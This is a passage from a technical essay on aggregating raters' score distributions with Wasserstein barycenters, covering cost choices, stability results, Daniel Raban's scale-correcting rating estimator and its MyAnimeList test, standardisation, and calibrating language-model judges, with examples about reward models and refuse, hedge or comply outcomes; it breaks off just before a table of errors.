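If one rater is certain of the lowest score and another of the highest, their barycenter moves from 3 to (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which lies between the fourth and fifth labels. With fixed support, it moves from the third label to the fourth. As with raters A and B, each candidate's average cost is the Fréchet variance plus the candidate's squared distance to the barycenter. *Total Variation Regularized Barycenters in Wasserstein Space* (2026) proves this identity for equally weighted raters. The Fréchet variance is 16, so the labels at 3, 4 and 9 have average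 costs of 20, 17 and 32.

To see what happens in general, let $g$ be an increasing relabelling. It keeps the scores in order, so a rater's quantile function changes from $Q_i(t)$ to $g(Q_i(t))$. The new barycenter has the quantile function

$$\sum_i w_i\, g\big(Q_i(t)\big)$$

If the ratings are rescaled by an increasing function $g$, the barycenter's quantile at $t$ becomes $\sum_i w_i\,g(Q_i(t))$. To keep its rank, the quantile would have to equal $g\big(\sum_i w_i Q_i(t)\big)$. For the two raters at the ends, the first expression is 5 and the second is $g(3) = 3$. The two are equal for all raters and weights only if $g$ is a straight line, which stretches every step equally.

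For an odd number of equally weighted raters, the Wasserstein median takes the middle one of the raters' values at each level. An increasing relabelling doesn't change which value is in the middle, so

$$\operatorname{med}_i\, g\big(Q_i(t)\big) = g\big(\operatorname{med}_i\, Q_i(t)\big)$$

The new median therefore gives each relabelled score the probability that the old median gave the original. In this example, each rater divides the probability equally between two halves of the quantile levels:

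| | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 2 |
| Second rater | 4 | 4 |
| Third rater | 2 | 5, relabelled 9 |
| Wasserstein median, either labelling | 2 | 4 |
| Barycenter, original labels | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Barycenter, new labels | 2.33 | 5 |

With an even number of raters, the median can be any value between the two middle scores. Always taking the lower middle score restores the property, because that score was also given by a rater.

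Relabelling doesn't change the linear pool's probabilities, but it does change the pool's mean, which also rises from 3 to 5 for the raters at the two ends. Developers who train reward models on mean scores therefore already assume that the steps are equal, and the barycenter extends this assumption to the whole distribution.

Some work on human preferences distinguishes ordered from unordered answers. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained language models to match different groups' opinions in surveys. They measured the match mainly by Wasserstein distance for a survey with ordered answers, and by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores distances between answers, for one with unordered answers. They did not compute barycenters, and their targets were another model's predictions of each group's answers.

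### The power of the distance

Even when everyone agrees on the positions of the outcomes, the result depends on the power to which we raise the distance. Brizzi, Friesecke and Ried (2024), in *p-Wasserstein barycenters*, study barycenters that minimise the average $p$-th power of the distance, for any $p$ above 1. Each group of matched outcomes still goes to its best central point, but this point is generally not the mean unless $p = 2$.

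Take the panel in which nine raters are certain of a harm score of 0 and the tenth is certain of 100. Setting the derivative of the average cost to zero gives the pooled score

$$z = \frac{100}{1 + 9^{1/(p-1)}}$$

| Power $p$ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled harm score | 1.2 | 10 | 25 | 32.5 | near 50 |

The Wasserstein median ($p = 1$) is 0. A higher power gives the lone rater more influence. A developer who blocks answers with a pooled score above 20 would allow this one at $p = 2$ but block it at $p = 3$.

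### Costs from word embeddings

A developer can take the costs from word embeddings instead of setting them by hand. An embedding gives each word a point in a space with many dimensions, so that words with similar uses lie close together. Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Barycenter Model Ensembling*, used embeddings to combine the predictions of several AI models. If word $i$ has the point $x_i$, moving probability from word $i$ to word $j$ costs $|x_i - x_j|^2$. Their algorithm, the Sinkhorn method for barycenters, uses these costs only through a table with entries $\exp(-|x_i - x_j|^2/\varepsilon)$. Probability moves easily between two words when their entry is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0. The same table can hold other information, such as synonym ratings, links in a knowledge graph, or penalties that users set for confusing two categories.

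One example compares two ways of pooling four image-captioning models' probabilities over a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The linear pool gave "car" 45%. It gave "fashion" 4%, mostly because one model gave that word 18%. The barycenter gave "car" only 3.7%, with "van", "truck" and "vehicle" close behind. Its top fifteen words left out "fashion" but included "wagon" and "buggy", which were in no single model's top fifteen.

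Regularisation can account for much of this flattening. In another run of the example, lowering $\varepsilon$ raised "car" from 10.5% to 41.9% with no change in the models' predictions. At the lowest setting, the output matched the logarithmic pool because the entries linking different words were so small that hardly any probability moved. This match is a side effect of the computation, not a property of the barycenter. A developer who reports only the embedding therefore omits a setting that can change the result as much as the embedding can.

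Dognin and colleagues found the method a viable alternative to the usual averages on tasks such as captioning, but similarity between words is a poor guide to closeness between judgements. Opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" often occur in similar sentences and so get similar embeddings. "Hedge" also has uses in gardening and finance that could move its embedding away from both "refuse" and "comply". If "refuse" and "comply" were 0.8 apart and "hedge" were 1.1 from each, $a^2 + b^2$ would be 2.42 and $D^2$ would be 0.64, so the barycenter would exclude hedging because of how people use the word.

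### Costs learned from data

In *Ground Metric Learning*, Cuturi and Avis (2011) describe the ground cost as the only parameter of a transport distance, and warn that the distance is useful only if this parameter is chosen carefully. Their method learns the costs from labelled distributions, adjusting them so that distributions with the same label are close together and those with different labels are far apart. They tested it on sorting images into two classes. *Ground Metric Learning on Graphs* (2019) describes later variants, including one that no longer requires the costs to form a true distance. *Unsupervised Ground Metric Learning using Wasserstein Singular Vectors* (2021) proposes a method that needs no labels.

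Another approach infers the cost that would explain observed matches. *Sparsistency for Inverse Optimal Transport* (2023) shows that this makes an otherwise very hard optimisation problem tractable. But rating data contain no such matches, because a table of scores doesn't record which of Ana's outcomes corresponds to which of Ben's.

To learn a cost between refuse, hedge and comply, a developer would also need labelled examples of panels whose judgements count as similar, and someone would have to decide which ones do. It may be simpler to ask people directly how different the outcomes are. A cost learned for images can be tested on how well it separates the classes because the correct classes are known, but there is no known correct answer for how bad it is to hedge instead of complying.

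### Weights across several attributes

When raters score several attributes, the cost needs a weight for each. With weights $v_a$, the cost between two sets of scores is $\sum_a v_a (x_a - y_a)^2$. *A Riemannian Approach to Ground Metric Learning for Optimal Transport* (2024) describes how to learn a more general cost, which replaces the weights with a matrix that can also account for overlap between attributes.

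If each rater gives only one score per attribute, the weights have no effect on the free-support barycenter, which is always the mean. They matter when raters express uncertainty, because they determine which outcomes the optimal plan matches. In the earlier example, raters C and D had two equally good matchings of their scores for helpfulness and brevity. The weighted cost is $16v_{\text{brevity}}$ for matching outcomes with equal helpfulness and $16v_{\text{helpfulness}}$ for matching those with equal brevity. If helpfulness has a weight of 1.01 and brevity a weight of 1, the barycenter keeps helpfulness at 1 or 5 and sets brevity to 3. If we swap the weights, it keeps brevity at 1 or 5 and sets helpfulness to 3.

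The units of each attribute can act as unintended weights. If helpfulness runs from 1 to 5 and harm from 0 to 100, then under squared distance a difference spanning the full range adds 16 to the cost for helpfulness and 10,000 for harm. The transport plan will match outcomes almost entirely by harm unless the developer rescales the attributes first.

Squared distance has one advantage here. If a rater adds a constant vector $s$ to all their scores, each cost becomes

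$$|x-y-s|^2 = |x-y|^2 - 2\,s\cdot(x-y) + |s|^2$$

The extra terms, averaged over a transport plan, depend only on the two distributions' means, so they are the same for every plan and don't change the matching. *Simple Approximative Algorithms for Free-Support Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) notes that other powers of the distance lack this property. In an experiment with elliptical shapes, matching by squared distance preserved the shape much better than matching by plain distance, which partly lost it. The choice of cost mattered more than whether the algorithm placed the matched points at their mean or their median.

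### What happens after a small change?

Stability theorems limit how far the barycenter can move when the raters' distributions or the cost change slightly. On a single scale, the result for distributions is as good as one could hope for. Carlier, Delalande and Mérigot (2022), in *Quantitative Stability of Barycenters in the Wasserstein Space*, show that if rater $i$'s distribution changes from $p_i$ to $p_i'$, the barycenter moves from $q$ to some $q'$ with

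$$W_2(q,q') \le \sum_i w_i\, W_2(p_i,p_i')$$

If one of ten raters switches from a firm 1 to a firm 5, the barycenter moves by at most 0.4. The theorem behind this bound requires only finite variances, which all bounded ratings have. It also limits the effect of small errors in the spacing of the scale. Relabelling 5 as 5.2 moves each rater's distribution, and hence the barycenter, by at most 0.2.

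The guarantee applies to free support. Suppose one rater is certain of a 2 and another of a 3. If the first rater's weight falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the second's rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the free-support barycenter moves from 2.49 to 2.51, but the fixed-support barycenter jumps from 2 to 3.

With several attributes, even the free-support barycenter can jump, as it does for C and D. Carlier, Delalande and Mérigot give a similar example in which an arbitrarily small change in one rater's distribution moves the barycenter by a full unit. To exclude such cases, they assume that some raters' distributions have densities that lie between two positive constants wherever they are positive, and that the region where they are positive meets certain conditions on its shape. The barycenter then moves by at most a constant times the sixth root of the average change in the raters' distributions. This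 guarantee is weak, since halving the bound requires a change 64 times smaller.

Scores from 1 to 5 have no density, so rating data don't meet these assumptions. Ford (2025), in *Quantitative Stability in Discrete Optimal Transport*, notes that stability without a density has been studied comparatively little, and partially analyses the discrete case. *Quantitative stability of optimal transport via regularization* (2026) describes recent progress on the exponents, but for transport maps between two distributions rather than for barycenters. The problem doesn't arise in datasets with one judgement per person, because their barycenter is the mean, which is stable in any number of dimensions.

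*Stability of Entropic Wasserstein Barycenters and application to random geometric graphs* (Theveneau and Keriven, 2022) proves that if no entry of the cost table changes by more than $\delta$, the minimum average cost changes by at most $\delta$. The paper points out that the barycenter itself can still change. In the example with plain distance, lowering the cost between hedge and each extreme from 1 to 0.99 makes hedge the only barycenter, while raising it to 1.01 excludes hedge from the barycenter. The minimum average cost differs by only 0.01 between the two cases.

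Theveneau and Keriven prove that the barycenter is stable under entropic regularisation, but their bound contains the factor $\exp(3(c_{\max}-c_{\min})/\varepsilon)$, where $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest costs. For refuse, hedge and comply with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about $10^{26}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The regularised answer is still quite stable here, with a probability for hedge of 36% in the first case and 31% in the second. But it is stable because the probability is spread almost evenly over all three outcomes, which makes the answer of very little use to a developer.

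The result is again less sensitive to the cost when there is a single scale and the support is free. *On the Geometry of Wasserstein Barycenter II* (2026) proves a bound on how far a pooled point moves when one cost replaces another, where both costs depend on the difference between points. If both have a curvature of at least $a$, and their slopes never differ by more than $\eta$, the pooled point moves by at most $\eta/a$. On a line, the optimal plan under any such cost keeps scores in order, so the same bound holds at every quantile level. Squared distance has a curvature of 2. If we replace it with a cost that is at least as curved and whose slope differs by at most 0.2, no quantile of the barycenter moves by more than 0.1. The bound does not apply to plain distance, which has no curvature.

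### Who decides which outcomes are close?

Choosing the costs between refuse, hedge and comply means deciding how well one response can substitute for another. A vague answer may be nearly as bad as a refusal when someone asks how to treat an overdose, while a partial answer may be nearly as bad as a full one when someone asks how to make a weapon. So the right costs depend on the prompt, and people who disagree about the response may also disagree about the costs.

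The cost can even overrule a majority. Suppose two raters are certain of refuse and one is certain of comply. Put refuse at 0, comply at 2 and hedge at $x$ between them. Refuse has an average squared cost of 4/3, and hedge has

$$\frac{2x^2 + (2-x)^2}{3}$$

Hedge has a lower total cost than refusal whenever $x$ is below 4/3. If a developer places hedge halfway, at 1, the pooled answer is a hedge, although two thirds of the raters want a refusal and nobody asked for a hedge. If the developer places it at 1.5, the pooled answer is a refusal. The choice of $x$ can therefore change the result without changing anyone's vote, so it is a value judgement rather than a technical detail.

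One defence of the barycenter is that other methods make such judgements without stating them. A mean score assumes equal steps between ratings, and a plurality vote treats every disagreement as equally large. A stated cost at least lets others see the assumption and object to it. This defence is good for a short table of costs with reasons attached. It is much weaker when the costs come from embeddings, because nobody can read a value judgement off hundreds of coordinates. It also doesn't count against the linear pool, which needs no distances until someone turns its probabilities into a decision.

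Raters could supply their own costs, since Theveneau and Keriven's formulation allows a separate cost table for each distribution. But doubling all the costs in one rater's table has the same effect as doubling that rater's weight. The developer would have to put the tables on a common scale, which requires another judgement about how much each rater's concerns should count.

To check how sensitive the result is to the choice of cost in a particular dataset, the developer can list the costs that a reasonable person might defend, including different spacings, powers and attribute weights, and recompute the pooled result under each. With entropic regularisation, the developer has to scale $\varepsilon$ in proportion to the costs, because multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten. A rule between the mean and the median, like the one in *Huber-Wasserstein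 barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026), could be another test case.

The check should include whether the decision changes, such as whether to block an answer, since a shift in the distribution may not affect it. It should also look for near-ties, by using a linear programme to find the highest and lowest probability of hedge among all distributions whose average cost is within, say, 1% of the minimum. When the cost between hedge and each extreme is 0.99, that range covers nearly all of the interval from 0 to 1, even though the barycenter is unique.

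The tipping point is often the most useful number to report. For the three raters above, it is 4/3, so people can discuss whether hedging is more or less than two thirds of the way from refusing to complying. If they can't agree, the raters' judgements don't determine what the model should do.

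## Can it correct for raters who use the scale differently?

A 4 from one rater may not mean the same as a 4 from another. In the invented table of scores, a 4 is the lowest score Ana gives, while Ben never goes above 3. Daniel Raban's *How should we aggregate ratings?* uses a barycenter to put such raters on a common scale. It averages personal scales, each the distribution of one person's scores over many items, and produces one score per item.

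Differences in how raters use the scale matter most when they judge different items. In an example from Raban's *The Problem With Averaging Ratings (And How to Fix It)*, Alice tends to score between 2 and 9 out of 10, and Bob between 8 and 10. If they score different job applicants, Bob's applicants have an unfair advantage.

### Scale functions and consensus

In Raban's model, each item has a quality score $x$ between 0 and 1, and rater $i$ gives it the score $\varphi_i(x)$. The scale function $\varphi_i$ can shift, stretch, bend or reorder the quality scores. We see only the reported scores. The raters are drawn at random from a population and nothing else is random, so the model doesn't allow for raters who would score the same item differently on another day.

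The reported scores can't reveal $x$ without further assumptions. If every rater put the items in reverse order, for example, nothing in the data would show it. Raban makes two assumptions:

- **Consensus scale.** The quality scores have the same distribution as the barycenter of the population's personal scales. Raban chooses the barycenter because converting everyone's scores to it changes them as little as possible, measured by average squared W2. The linear pool of the personal scales would contain only scores that raters can give, which would leave many items tied.
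- **Consensus order.** After we convert all scores to the consensus scale, a better item has a higher average score across the population. Some raters may still reverse the order.

"Quality" therefore means the population's average opinion on an average scale. If most raters mistake a fluent but wrong answer for a good one, its quality in this sense is high.

### The estimator, worked by hand

Let $F_i(r)$ be the share of rater $i$'s scores that are at or below $r$, and let $\bar Q$ be the barycenter's quantile function, which is the average of the raters' quantile functions. The first step converts each score to the consensus scale and averages the results for each item:

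$$R_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar Q\big(F_i(r_i)\big)$$

The second step keeps the order of the items but rescales their scores to match the barycenter. If $F_0$ gives the share of items whose first-step score is at or below a given value, the final score is

$$R = \bar Q\big(F_0(R_0)\big)$$

Sorted from lowest to highest, Ana's scores are 4, 4, 5, 5, Ben's are 1, 2, 3, 3 and Chloe's are 1, 2, 4, 5. Averaging the three lowest scores, then the three second-lowest and so on gives a barycenter with equal probability on 2, 2.67, 4 and 4.33. Half of Ana's scores are at or below 4, so her 4 becomes the second of these four values, 2.67. All her scores are at or below 5, so her 5 becomes the last, 4.33.

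| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 → 4.33 | 4 → 2.67 | 5 → 4.33 | 4 → 2.67 |
| Ben | 3 → 4.33 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 4.33 | 2 → 2.67 |
| Chloe | 1 → 2 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 2.67 | 5 → 4.33 |
| Plain average | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| After step 1 | 3.56 | 2.89 | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| After step 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.33 | 2.67 |

The plain average puts answer 4 first, and the estimator puts it third. Ana and Ben both score answers 1 and 3 one point above answer 4, while Chloe scores them three or four points below it. Converting the scores widens Ana's and Ben's gaps to 1.67 points.

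This is an improvement if Chloe just likes to use the whole scale. If she cares more about the differences between answers, she should have more influence, as she does in the plain average. The scores can't show which explanation is correct, and the estimator always adjusts them as if the first were. It uses only the share of a rater's scores at or below each score, so a rater who scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 5 gets the same converted scores as one who scores them 1, 3, 4 and 5. Without ties or missing scores, step 1 works like a Borda count, with the points for each rank taken from the barycenter.

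The second step gives the highest barycenter value to whichever item ranked first, however much the raters disagreed about it. Answer 3 therefore ends up with 4.33, although its three scores were 5, 3 and 2. A developer who only wants to know which answer is best can skip this step, because it never changes the order. But a reward model trained on the final scores with squared error will learn wider gaps between answers than step 1 produced.

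Raban's code gives tied scores the highest value they could take, as in the table. If a rater gives everything a 4, all those 4s become the top score on the consensus scale, which is unfair to items that this rater didn't see. Raban suggests averaging over the tied levels if the results come out too high. Averaging turns the constant 4s into the barycenter's mean, and it leaves the order and the final scores in the small table unchanged.

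### Agreement and reversal

If everyone rates every item and agrees on the order, the estimator returns the plain average. An item at the 70th percentile of one rater's scores is then at the 70th percentile of everyone's. The barycenter averages the raters' scores at each percentile, so at the 70th it averages their scores for that item. Each rater's converted score is already the item's plain average, and neither step changes it. Differences in scale alone therefore do no harm when no ratings are missing.

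To show what disagreement does, Raban uses quality scores spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4, with scale functions

$$\varphi_i(x) = \tfrac12 + \alpha_i\big(x - \tfrac12\big)$$

A rater with a large $\alpha_i$ spreads the scores out, and one with a negative $\alpha_i$ reverses their order. The consensus-scale assumption requires the average absolute value of $\alpha_i$ to be 1.

Suppose three quarters of raters have $\alpha_i = 1$ and the rest have $\alpha_i = -1$. An item of quality 0.7 gets 0.7 from the first group and 0.3 from the second, so its average is 0.6. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions doesn't help, because the average is still halfway between the item's quality and 0.5. Step 1 also gives 0.6, since everyone's scores already have the same distribution. Step 1's scores run from 0.375 to 0.625, and step 2 stretches them back to the range from 0.25 to 0.75, which returns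 the item to 0.7.

In this case the plain average still gets the order right, but it can get the order wrong if the raters who reverse it also use a wider scale. Suppose 60% of raters have $\alpha_i = 0.5$ and 40% have $\alpha_i = -1.75$. The average of $|\alpha_i|$ is still 1, but the average of $\alpha_i$ is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the plain average reverses the majority's order. Step 1 gives every rater the same spread, which makes the slope 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and restores the majority's order.

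In the first example, if a quarter of raters misread the scale, 0.7 is a better estimate of what people think than 0.6. If that quarter really dislike what the others like, 0.6 is the average opinion, and 0.7 overstates how well people will receive the item. Raban's scale functions don't distinguish between these cases. *Nonparametric Preference Completion* (2017) separates them by letting an item's value depend on the user, then applying a personal transformation that can change the spacing between scores but not reverse their order. The model is designed to recover a separate ranking for each user, so it doesn't need a consensus order.

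### How many raters does it need?

Raban proves that the estimator converges to the quality scores as the number of raters grows. For $M$ items with different quality scores and $n$ raters who score them all, the expected root-mean-square error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt n} + 4M e^{-n\delta^2/8}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest gap between two items' expected scores on the consensus scale. The first term is the error in estimating the scale, and the second is the risk of getting the order wrong. The second shrinks much faster as $n$ grows, so the error eventually falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which means that four times as many raters halve it. No estimator could have a faster rate in general, because the problem includes the case where everyone agrees on the order and the estimator is an ordinary average.

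The guarantee is of little use to a small panel. With ten items and a smallest gap of 0.1 (0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the second term stays above 1 until there are about 3,000 raters. An error on a scale from 0 to 1 can't be larger than 1 anyway. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Most tables of ratings have gaps, and Raban proves another theorem for them. It covers a finite set of quality scores and makes four assumptions:

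- **Consensus scale.** The quality scores have the same distribution as the population barycenter of personal scales, now computed from the scores that people actually gave.
- **Consensus order.** Better items still have higher expected scores when we convert each rater's scores using only the items that this person rated.
- **Balanced choices.** At every quantile level, a rater's observed score is on average what it would be if that person had rated everything.
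- **Independence.** Which people rate which items has nothing to do with their scale functions.

If every item also has at least $64\log(n)/\delta^2$ ratings, the expected error is at most $7M/\sqrt n$. The constants are very large, though Raban did not try to make them small. With a smallest gap of 0.1, fewer than about 70,000 raters could not supply enough ratings per item, even if all of them rated every item.

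On public websites, independence is doubtful because people choose what to rate. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, which uses data from two film-rating sites, points out that a person's experience can affect both what they choose and how they score it. A developer who pays raters can assign answers at random, which makes independence much more plausible. But random assignment does not guarantee each rater a balanced set of answers, because a handful of scores rarely covers a person's full range.

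### A test on 46 million ratings

Raban's main test uses data from MyAnimeList, a website where people score Japanese animation from 1 to 10. The dataset has over 46 million ratings of over 14,000 titles by more than 300,000 users. Raban removed users and titles with fewer than ten ratings, then adapted the estimator to handle missing scores.

Two statistics, both between 0 and 1, measure agreement. Scale concordance is the variance of the barycenter divided by the average variance of the personal scales. Rating concordance is the variance of the items' scores after step 1, divided by the same average. If raters give rankings instead of scores, rating concordance equals Kendall's W, a long-established measure of agreement between rankings. On MyAnimeList, scale concordance was 0.814 and rating concordance was 0.178. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, they are 0.79 and 0.10.

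Raban concludes that users have similarly shaped scales but disagree strongly about which titles are better. Scale concordance doesn't measure how severe the raters are, because it is 1 whenever the personal scales are shifted copies of one another. A rater who scores everything three points lower than everyone else doesn't reduce it. Both stable differences in taste and random inconsistency lower rating concordance, so we can't use it to determine how much of the disagreement is stable taste.

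With so little agreement, even a well-estimated consensus score may not help an individual much. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with simulated markets. Ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone had the same tastes. When tastes differed, combined ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour.

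On MyAnimeList, switching from the plain average to the estimator moved a title by 11% of the length of the list on average, or about 1,500 places. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 33%. To compare the rankings, Raban looked at how users had scored the titles at the top of each, averaging first within each user and then across users:

| Measure | Top 50, plain average | Top 50, estimator | Top 100, plain average | Top 100, estimator |
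|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 10 | 8.89 | 8.98 | 8.80 | 8.88 |
| Mean position within the user's own scores | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| Share at or above the user's own mean | 64.9% | 70.0% | 61.8% | 64.4% |

The estimator does better every time, but the gains are small. In the top 50, the mean score rises by less than a tenth of a point. The estimator also has a built-in advantage on the last two measures, because they compare each score with the user's other scores, which is the information the estimator uses to rank titles.

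Raban says the matter could be settled by showing the new ranking to some users and the old one to others, then comparing what they watch and how they score it. No such trial was run. The comparison used existing scores from people who had chosen to watch each title, so the two lists may have had different audiences. The estimator ranked the second season of *Owarimonogatari* first, while the plain average placed it outside the top ten. Raban explains that this less popular title came first because almost everyone who watched it put it near the top of their scores. But people who watch a second season have usually enjoyed the first. Most titles in both top tens are sequels, so this selection probably affects both methods, and correcting for personal scales does not remove it.

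Raban also checked how often each ranking agreed with the majority of users who had scored both titles in a pair. The plain average agreed 85.47% of the time and the estimator 85.15%, so they performed about equally well by this measure.

A Bradley–Terry ranking agreed with majorities only 49.79% of the time, about as often as a random ranking would. A failed fit seems a more likely explanation than Raban's suggestion that the model may be unsuitable for numerical ratings. The fit used the same ratings, counting a win whenever a user scored one title above another. With complete comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks items by their probability of beating a random rival, and that ranking should agree with majorities far more often than chance. Gaps in the data could lower the agreement, but it's hard to see how they would reduce it to chance. The result is therefore not good evidence against Bradley–Terry,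 which leaves the plain average as the only meaningful comparison for the estimator on these data.

Raban also tests the estimator on simulated data where a quarter of raters reverse the order. It recovers the quality scores much better than the plain average does, as the theory predicts, since the simulation follows the model. Another test uses more than 300,000 restaurant reviews from the delivery service Foodpanda in Bangladesh. The average scores lie mostly between 2 and 3.5 stars, while the estimator's scores have peaks near 1 and 5. Raban argues that these peaks make good and bad restaurants easier to tell apart, and that a score of 5 means people tend to give a restaurant 5 stars. But step 2 produces the peaks by design, because it gives the restaurants' scores the same distribution as the users' average personal scale, so the best restaurant would get a top score even if opinions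 of it were sharply divided.

### Is standardising enough?

Researchers have long dealt with raters who use the same scale differently. *Scaling of Ratings*, a report by Brown and Daniel for the US Forest Service, compares the simple mean with standardised scores, regression and a method based on Thurstone's law of categorical judgment, a psychological model of how people sort things into categories.

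Standardising is the easiest correction. We subtract the rater's mean $m_i$ from each score and divide by the rater's standard deviation $s_i$:

$$z = \frac{r - m_i}{s_i}$$

We then average these z-scores for each item. Across Ana, Ben and Chloe, the averages for answers 1 to 4 are 0.21, −0.63, 0.42 and −0.01. The order is answer 3, then 1, 4 and 2, the same as with Raban's estimator. Dividing by the standard deviation is what changes the order here, because in a complete table, subtracting each rater's mean lowers every item's average by the same amount.

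The two methods are closely related. If all personal scales have the same shape and differ only by shifting and stretching, then a rater's score and its converted value have the same z-score. Writing $\bar m$ and $\bar s$ for the averages of the raters' means and standard deviations, Raban's converted score is

$$\bar Q\big(F_i(r)\big) = \bar m + \bar s\,\frac{r - m_i}{s_i}$$

The first step then gives the same ranking as standardising. The barycenter adds something only when the shapes differ, for example if one rater mostly uses the two ends of the scale and another mostly uses the middle. The MyAnimeList statistics don't show how common this is. A scale concordance of 0.814 could come entirely from scales with the same shape, if their standard deviations varied by about 48% around the mean. Raban did not compare the estimator with standardising, so its results don't show whether the extra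 flexibility helps.

There is some reason to think it can. *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* warns that simple corrections, such as those that assume linear biases, often do poorly because people's miscalibrations are far more complicated. Standardising applies a linear correction to each rater's scores, whereas matching quantiles allows for any distortion that preserves the rater's order. But matching quantiles requires estimating a whole distribution for each rater instead of the two numbers needed for standardising. With 20 scores per rater, standardising could well be more accurate.

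Standardising also leaves a good deal of noise. *TangoFlux* (2024), which presents a text-to-audio model, standardised each annotator's scores but cautioned that differences between annotators could still affect the results. It therefore also used rankings and Elo scores, which are based on pairwise comparisons.

Both corrections assume that each rater saw a comparable mix of items. If Bob's job applicants really were better than Alice's, both methods would penalise them for it. Rasch measurement can avoid this error if enough raters overlap on the same items, because it estimates the rater's severity and the item's level together. Sachdeva and Boudol used a version of it to compare language models with people, giving each model a single severity value on a scale already fitted to human ratings. Every model flagged hate speech more readily than the median human rater. A single value can't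 describe a rater who is strict about some questions and lenient about others, so they also estimated how far each model departed from its usual severity on each question.

A coarse rating scale limits every method. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2026) study raters who only say whether they like an item, each with a different threshold. They find that the order of the items is difficult to recover when the thresholds are unknown, even if all the raters agree on that order.

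### Ratings of language models' answers

Raban tested the estimator on anime, restaurants and simulated data, not on judgements of language models' answers. *QoNext* (2025) standardised each rater's scores for such answers, rescaled them to run from 1 to 5 and averaged them. More than 70 people had scored the answers from 1 to 5 for content, responsiveness and overall impression. Each session covered 54 question-answer pairs, and the study collected 15,768 ratings in total. The study shows that standardising is practical when people rate dozens of answers each, but not that it made the results more accurate.

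Many preference datasets are less suitable. A choice between two answers has no personal scale to correct. In HelpSteer3-Preference, matching quantiles could change the sign of a score and so reverse the preference. For example, if a rater happened to see the better answer first in most pairs, it could turn some weak preferences for the first answer into preferences for the second. Scores in that dataset also differ between contractors. If one contractor's raters had easier prompts, as Wang and colleagues suspect they may have, a correction would erase a real difference between the prompts. Raban also warns against building one scale from items that aren't comparable, which could apply to a dataset that mixes poems with tax advice.

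Language models that serve as raters are a more promising use, because they can score thousands of items and often use the scale very differently. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the distributions of scores for SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries. For relevance, they were:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2% | 5% | 27% | 44% | 22% |
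| Mistral-v3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Gemini-Flash | 3% | 36% | 53% | 8% | 0% |

If we convert the models' scores to the human scale by matching quantiles and averaging over ties, a 3 from Gemini-Flash becomes about 4.3 and a 5 from Mistral-v3 becomes about 3.9, which reverses their order. But the conversion can't recover distinctions that are missing from the original scores, and Mistral-v3's scores don't distinguish between 95% of the summaries.

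The prompt can also change how a model uses a scale. With four examples in the prompt, the share of summaries to which Gemini-Flash gave a 5 for fluency rose from 1% to 68%, compared with 88% for human raters. A few examples may therefore partly replace a statistical correction. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested scales with 3 to 21 points and found that the distribution of toxicity scores varied greatly with the number of points. For political leaning, models put between 44% and 67% of texts in the middle category, depending on the scale, compared with 19% in the human labels. A developer who changes the prompt or the number of points should therefore re-estimate the model's personal scale before converting its scores.

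## Does it converge when each rater gives few, noisy ratings?

An estimated barycenter depends on two sample sizes: the number of raters, $n$, and the number of ratings from each rater, $m$. If $m$ stays small, the estimate generally converges to a distribution that is too narrow, even as $n$ grows. The linear pool doesn't have this problem, even with only one rating per rater.

What counts as a rating depends on the distribution we want to estimate. For one person's view of one answer, $m$ is the number of times that person judges that answer, on occasions far enough apart that they don't repeat what they remember. In preference datasets, $m$ is normally 1. For a personal scale, $m$ is the number of items the person has scored. If raters state their probabilities, as they did in the experiment by Collins and colleagues, we have each distribution without sampling, and only $n$ matters. The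 theorems come from general statistics, and statisticians have tried the methods on simulations and on data such as virus sequences and children's weights, but not on preferences.

### When every rater gives many ratings

*Existence and Consistency of Wasserstein Barycenters* proves that the barycenter of the observed ratings approaches the barycenter of the raters' true distributions as each rater gives more ratings. It also proves that the barycenter of a random panel approaches that of the whole population as the panel grows.

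Bigot, Gouet and colleagues (2017), in *Minimax convergence rate for estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of random measures*, work out how fast this happens on a single scale. They assume that the raters are a random draw from a population and that each gives $m$ independent ratings. The usual estimate is the barycenter of the observed ratings, found by averaging the raters' sorted ratings. Let $Q$ be the quantile function of the population barycenter, $V$ the population's Fréchet variance, and $Y_{(1)} \le \dots \le Y_{(m)}$ a sorted sample of $m$ draws from that barycenter. The expected squared W2 error is exactly

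$$\frac{V}{n} + \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^m \mathrm{Var}\big(Y_{(j)}\big) + \sum_{j=1}^m \int_{(j-1)/m}^{j/m} \big(\mathbb E[Y_{(j)}] - Q(t)\big)^2 dt$$

The term $V/n$ is the error from sampling only part of the population. The sum of variances is the random error in the sorted ratings, which also shrinks as $n$ grows. The integrals are a bias that doesn't depend on $n$, so only more ratings per rater can reduce them.

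Suppose a developer can pay for 100 ratings of one answer for harm, from 0 to 100. Each rater's distribution is uniform over a range 40 points wide, and the centres of these ranges have a standard deviation of 15. The formula gives these typical errors, in points:

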